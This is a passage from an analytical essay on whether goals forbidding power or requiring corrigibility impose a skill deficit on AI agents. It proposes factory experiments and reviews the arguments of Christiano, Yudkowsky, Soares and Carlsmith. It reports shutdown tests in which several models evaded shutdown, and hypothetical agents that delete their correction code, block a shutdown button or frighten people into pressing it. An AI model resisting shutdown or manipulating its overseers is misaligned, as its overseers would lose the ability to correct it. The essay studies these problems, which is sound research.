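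All 64 agents would then share any peculiarity of that one starting model. Eight starting models with eight branches each would take 272,000 hours and show whether the result depended on the starting point. But both designs would save most of the money by not training each agent from scratch, so the laboratory would introduce the rule only in the last tenth of training, when the agents already had skills to overwrite.

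### What each pattern of results would support

Before training begins, the laboratory should write down which results would support which conclusions. Otherwise it could explain away any loss as poor training or treat it as a handicap. In the table below, the goal-holders have passed the check on their goals unless otherwise noted.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents with the real rule and agents with the placebo trail agents with no rule by the same amount | A cost of learning or following any rule, unrelated to power |
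| The real rule lowers scores only where power is useful, and by the same amount for goal-holders and paid agents | An output cost, with no sign of a skill deficit |
| Goal-holders trail paid agents, but the gap shrinks as training methods improve | A training cost |
| Goal-holders trail paid agents by a similar amount on both kinds of task, under many different and well-tuned methods | A general skill deficit for this goal, more convincingly the more the methods differ |
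| Goal-holders trail paid agents only where power is useful, under many different and well-tuned methods | A skill deficit tied to giving up power, or a useful habit that every method found hard to remove |
| Paid agents trail goal-holders | Poorly trained paid agents, and no evidence against the strong thesis |
| Agents with the real rule match agents with the placebo even where power is useful | A failure to install the goal, or a task on which these agents couldn't make use of power |
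| The experiment detects no gap between goal-holders and paid agents | An upper limit on the sum of the skill deficit and any extra training cost, which is tighter the more agents the laboratory trained |

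## From trained models to ideal agents

Suppose the laboratory runs its best experiment, and goal-holders and paid agents both score 69. The strong orthogonality thesis is about the best possible agent of each kind, and neither group is likely to contain one. If the best possible paid agent would score 90, the goal-holders fall 21 points short of it. Training could account for all 21 points, or for 16 of them, with a real skill deficit accounting for the other 5. A tie makes a large deficit less plausible but doesn't rule one out.

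A clear gap would not settle the question either, since some untried design might still close it.

Both results would also come from agents with limited ability and fixed weights, working in a factory without rivals. The thesis covers much more capable agents, including ones that rewrite themselves. The main arguments that restricted goals cause a real deficit are about those agents, so it matters what each argument implies for the systems we can test.

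### How a small cost could change with ability

Suppose an agent has to spend some of its computing power on keeping its restricted goal. The cost could change in several ways as agents get larger:

| Computing power | Fixed cost of 5 units | Constant share | Growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 15% |

A handicap of fixed size would eventually become negligible, satisfying even Christiano's strict standard. One that stayed at 5 percent would satisfy only Yudkowsky's looser standard, and one that grew as a percentage would eventually fail both. An experiment on the smallest agents couldn't tell these cases apart.

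Testing agents of several sizes would help, but a loss of this kind is hard to detect. If doubling an agent's computing power adds 2 points to its score, losing 5 percent of that power lowers the score by 2 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.15 points. With a spread of 1 point between training runs, the laboratory would need more than 700 agents of each kind to detect that loss reliably, compared with 16 for a loss of 1 point.

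### What holding a goal might cost

In his comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano suggests several ways the strong thesis could fail. One is that a powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and some of them may become better at spreading themselves than at serving the agent's goal, like a department that works mainly to increase its own budget. Keeping them in check might take constant effort. An agent that wants only to reproduce and expand its influence could put less effort into this and let its character drift toward whatever competes best.

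Christiano adds that any competent agent may need such discipline, in which case only the extra effort would matter. Suppose a paid agent uses 10 of every 100 hours of computing to keep its processes working together. An agent with the steel rule as its own goal uses 15, because it also has to stop them from drifting toward control of the steel supply. The extra 5 hours would contribute to a skill deficit. A goal that forbids power might take a lot of extra computing to protect in this way, since the processes that spread best would often be the ones that gather resources.

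The factory experiment can't measure how much computing agents need to prevent goal drift if their weights stay fixed while they work. A better test would let agents retrain parts of themselves over many months and record how much computing they use to prevent drift. Making them compete for computing power might speed up the drift, but researchers would still have to score each agent on its own goal, because an agent that kept its goal and merely lost ground to agents that grabbed more resources would have suffered a competitive loss.

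Christiano also considers what he calls sensory optimization, which means pursuing goals defined by an agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal. Some useful algorithms might work only on goals of this kind, and adapting them to goals about the outside world might take a constant share of an agent's resources. A paid agent could avoid using those resources by pursuing its payment signal instead.

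To look for the effect, the laboratory could install an output meter that no agent can tamper with, then compare agents that want a high reading with agents that want the output itself. Both kinds need the same plans, so a gap between them that stayed a constant share of computing power as the agents grew would support Christiano's suggestion. Finding no gap would count against it only for the algorithms tested.

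Complicated goals might also take up room. Perhaps a system can't direct a general-purpose part of itself toward a goal unless that part already contains some information about the goal. Christiano imagines a system that devotes 0.0000001 percent of its storage to its goal, or one bit in a billion. At that rate, a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe fits only into parts with at least

1,000 / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹² bits,

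or about 125 gigabytes. A 100-bit goal would fit into parts a tenth as large. The system could store an indirect description instead, such as "whatever is written in that envelope," but even this might be longer than the simplest goals.

If Christiano is right, an agent with a complicated goal would be less efficient than one with a simple goal. That would count against the thesis under Yudkowsky's proposed standard, which compares an agent with any rival that has equal resources. The inefficiency might not be a skill deficit, though, because an agent hired to pursue the same 1,000-bit goal has to direct its parts toward the same task and may need just as much room. The laboratory could test this by lengthening the steel rule with exceptions that never apply in the factory, then checking whether agents that hold the goal fall behind agents paid to pursue it as the rule grows, but a loss of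 one part in a billion would be too small to show up in any realistic test score.

Christiano gives more weight to the fact that nobody really knows how such systems would work than to any of these mechanisms. This is a good reason not to be 99 percent confident in the thesis. But it implies nothing specific about trained models, so no experiment on them could directly confirm or refute it.

### Why accepting correction might be "anti-natural"

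Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its developers correct it, change its goals or shut it down.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles. A developer's safeguard is also an obstacle whenever it makes the AI's objective harder to reach, and the AI will find ways around it with the same kind of thinking it uses to solve technical problems. Developers could try to make the AI suspend this thinking whenever someone wants to correct it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such exceptions to be fragile. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" and predict that trying to make an AI both very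 capable and very corrigible will probably "break the AI's capability, break its corrigibility, or both."

This could mean that capable, corrigible minds are hard to produce, or that they would be weaker once produced. Only the second claim bears on the skill deficit. If one training run in a million produced a corrigible agent, and that agent did its job as well as a hired agent, the strong thesis would survive.

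An analogy in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) fits the claim about production. He compares teaching corrigibility to getting a system that has learned general arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve this on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to fail on new ones.

One could also use the analogy to argue that restricted goals weaken an agent. A system that really believed the false sum could subtract 444 from both sides and conclude that 0 = 111. To avoid such conclusions, it would have to keep the false sum separate from the rest of its arithmetic, which would take effort and might cause mistakes.

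But a preference differs from a false belief, because an agent that doesn't want a second factory can still agree with everyone else about how much it would produce. Yudkowsky relies on this difference when he defends orthogonality. On Arbital, he considers the objection that his arguments would equally support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. He replies that an agent can want paperclips and still be just as good at science, and that no comparable argument applies to an agent with the false belief. *AGI Ruin* adds that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but not at unusual goals.

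That difference also helps explain why a goal could be hard to install. Training tends to correct an agent's false beliefs, but an agent with the wrong goal may still do well on every training example. The claim about production therefore fits Yudkowsky's other views better. Under that claim, he can expect corrigible agents to be very hard to make and still be confident in the strong thesis.

### What shutdown tests can show

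Most existing experiments also bear on production. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate at which they resisted shutdown fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. In a later test of three leading models, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply.

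These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. An employee of Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, disputes this in a comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, noting that some models resisted even after explicit instructions about priorities. Either way, the experiment tested whether models allowed the shutdown, not whether the compliant ones were worse at mathematics, so it provides no evidence that accepting correction weakens an agent.

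Yudkowsky and Soares have a general reason to distrust such tests. In supplementary material that the same post reproduces, they imagine making a coworker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army. An AI that can't defeat its developers is likewise in a different situation from one that can.

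Another commenter objects that people who hold this view count a model's resistance as confirmation but dismiss its obedience by saying the model isn't intelligent enough. The criticism is fair when someone chooses the interpretation after seeing the result. If weak models are poor evidence about superintelligence, their resistance should count for little too.

A laboratory could test the claim about weakness more directly by training agents to accept correction, keeping the ones that still accept it in unfamiliar situations, and comparing them with paid agents on problems that require unusual solutions. A gap that widened as the agents became more capable, under many training methods, would support the claim. If no gap appeared, that would count against the claim up to the highest level of ability tested. Neither result would show how an agent would behave if it knew it could defeat its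 developers.

### Keeping a goal after training

Under Yudkowsky's rule, special difficulty in keeping a goal counts against the strong thesis, but difficulty in installing it does not. How hard a goal is to install doesn't determine how hard it is to keep.

Most goals give an agent a reason to keep them. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then murder people. An agent that counts any future with a second factory as a total failure has a similar reason to keep its rule, since without it the agent might later buy one.

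This makes a ban on power quite different from corrigibility. The agent would resist attempts to remove the ban, even by its developers. An argument that corrigible agents are weak would therefore not automatically apply to agents whose goals forbid power.

Corrigibility is harder to keep because it requires an agent to give up its current goal. Yudkowsky and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, studied this problem by imagining a button that switches an AI from one goal to another. Suppose the first goal, U₁, is to make steel goods, and the second, U₂, is to shut down cleanly. The AI expects to score 10 on U₁ if it keeps working and 6 on U₂ if someone presses the button.

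If the AI has only the first goal and can edit its own code, it will delete the lines that switch it to the second. A programmer might instead give it a combined goal, V, which equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the button and U₂ if somebody has. The AI now has a reason to keep the code, but it will try to stop people from pressing the button, because 10 is more than 6.

The programmer could rescale U₂ so that shutting down also scores 10. But if a machine then breaks and the expected score for working falls to 7, the AI can gain 3 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The researchers held workshops on the problem but didn't find a satisfactory solution. This is some evidence that corrigibility is hard to specify, but it doesn't show how well a correctly specified corrigible agent would work.

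*Foom and Doom 2* calls a related worry the Internal Competition Argument. An agent might care partly about future outcomes and partly about other things, such as obeying a rule. As it reflects on its preferences, the ones about outcomes might crowd out the rest. If the agent has both the steel rule and a separate desire for output, that desire could lead it to weaken the rule. If it instead has a single goal on which any output counts as zero once it breaks the rule, it has no separate desire that weakening the rule would help satisfy.

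Researchers can learn little about upkeep from ordinary test scores, because current language models don't usually change their weights during a task. They could instead let agents write the instructions and training data for their successors over many generations. They would record how often the steel rule survived, how much effort the agents spent preserving it, and how well the factory ran, then compare the results with those of hired agents under contract to preserve the rule. If the rule survived with little effort, that would be evidence against the claim that upkeep is a significant burden at that level of ability, though a much more capable agent might have new ways of changing itself.

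### Designs that accept any goal

A defender of the thesis can point to theoretical agents that would work with any goal. One simple kind considers every possible policy π, predicts what would follow from it, and chooses the policy with the highest expected score on a goal U:

best policy = the π that maximizes E[U | π].

A programmer can replace U with a score for paperclips, happiness or steel goods made without controlling the supply, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Arbital concludes that there is no particular goal that all possible minds must share.

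However, these agents are larger than the environments they act in and use enormous amounts of computing power. Christiano accepts that unbounded agents can probably have any goal, though he isn't certain even of that. He replies that we can't learn anything about efficiency from them. If every practical agent with a restricted goal needed 5 percent more computing than its rivals, the formula would still work perfectly for an agent with unlimited computing power.

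The simplest of these agents also can't modify themselves. Researchers have therefore studied tiling agents, which can build successors that keep the same goal. According to Arbital, the most advanced design as of early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it considered. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) grows from about 4 billion when n is 5 to about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10.

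Yudkowsky argues that anyone who doubts the thesis must now claim that researchers can make these designs efficient for some goals but not for others. That seems right, but Christiano proposes mechanisms by which this could happen. Even if a design works slowly for every goal, a shortcut might help with some goals more than others.

The unbounded constructions are mathematical results about agents that nobody can build, so observations of trained models cannot refute them. Experiments can show whether practical designs lose efficiency with some goals. In small gridworlds, the best possible agents have no deficit on the measures described earlier, but those worlds are too simple to require self-modification or much internal organization.

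### Narrower kinds of corrigibility

Perhaps corrigibility looks unnatural because researchers have defined it too broadly. *Simplifying Corrigibility* starts from five requirements in a 2015 paper from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. The agent should shut down on request, not prevent its shutdown, not try to cause its shutdown, not create incorrigible agents, and otherwise pursue some goal. The essay argues that only the ban on preventing shutdown is anti-natural, meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't easily capture it. Developers can write other safety properties into the goal.

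The essay treats creating an incorrigible AI like starting a nuclear war. Both are disasters that a good goal should rule out, so an agent could avoid them for the same reason it avoids any bad result.

It also seems possible to include limits on power in a goal, although ranking final states may not be enough. A commenter asks how the physical state of the universe in 100 years could show whether a person had been manipulated in 2032. In the ten-step factory task, an agent could take control of the steel supply at step 4 and give it back by step 10. The goal would have to score the whole history to penalize this. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues that an agent can have stable preferences of this kind, because reflective consistency doesn't require it to care only about future states.

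The ban on preventing shutdown still needs a solution. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to turn an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The agent's reward for either version is

the predicted score of the action if the agent rejects updates at no cost + δ if it accepts them,

where δ is a small bonus. The prediction already covers the future, so the agent considers only the immediate reward.

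Suppose our factory agent expects its developers to redirect it. Under its original goal, working normally would yield 10 units if it could keep that goal and 4 if it accepted the update. Disabling the update channel takes time but would still yield 8 units, so an ordinary agent disables it. Under the new goal, working normally is worth 10 and disabling the channel is worth 8, because both values are calculated as if the agent could reject updates without losing any units. The agent therefore does best by working normally and accepting updates, which earns it a reward of 10 + δ.

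The abstract of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. If developers redirect the agent, it may produce fewer of the units it was originally making, but so would a hired agent under the same terms. The loss is therefore in output rather than skill. Tests on trained agents could show whether the method works without a skill deficit at their level of ability, but not whether much more capable agents could still accurately predict what would happen if they rejected updates.

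*Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* challenges the word "anti-natural" more directly. In its opening example, people working in the same restaurant all benefit from a few common habits that keep them out of one another's way, whatever each person ultimately wants. The essay suggests building a mind whose highest goals are like these shared intermediate goals, and argues that this would be a natural structure for a general-purpose mind. Researchers could train agents to share a workplace with colleagues whose aims they don't know, then test whether the agents also accept correction and remain good at their jobs. Success would show that accepting correction and doing the job well are compatible in that setting, but not whether they stay compatible when an agent has a chance to escape human control, which a kitchen doesn't offer.

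### AI that follows instructions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doubts that useful AI has to be a powerful pursuer of long-term outcomes. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely. Such an AI would choose actions that follow its instructions, without trying to maximize how many instructions it follows over its lifetime. It would therefore obey an instruction to shut down, even though it could then follow no more.

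In the factory, this kind of agent could use the steel rule as a filter. It would reject the 21-unit plan because that plan involves gaining control, then choose the best plan left, which makes 10 units. It has no reason to search for plans as far as possible from gaining control, and such a search might leave it too timid to run the factory at all.

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and that restrictions will get in the way. For instance, an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money. Besides this loss of output, Carlsmith worries that the AI will look for the permitted plan closest to a forbidden one, such as controlling the steel supply through a company not named in the rule. The agent's skill at finding such plans would show that the rule failed to cover what its writers meant to forbid, not that the agent was weak.

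Choosing how much weight to give the rule is also difficult. If it has too little, the agent will break it when the reward is high enough, but if it is absolute, the agent may refuse useful work because of tiny risks. Suppose each of the ten steps carries a 0.1 percent chance of accidentally gaining control. An agent that gets no reward after a violation would still work and make about 9.9 units on average, while one that refused any risk would make none. This refusal doesn't show a lack of skill, since a skilled contractor facing an unlimited fine would also refuse to work.

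Critics also argue that agents without a consistent goal over time will waste resources, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Carlsmith replies that the size of the loss matters. Charisma and energy contribute more to a person's success than avoiding such trades does, and the same might be true of AIs. The laboratory could offer these trades to both kinds of agent and measure how much each loses, although the losses might increase if rivals deliberately looked for weaknesses.

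Carlsmith's main hope is that AIs of intermediate ability will follow instructions well enough to help with alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Experiments on trained systems can test this hope fairly directly, because these AIs would be much closer to those systems than ideal agents are. They could be useful even with a 10 percent skill deficit, so their usefulness wouldn't show that the deficit was zero.
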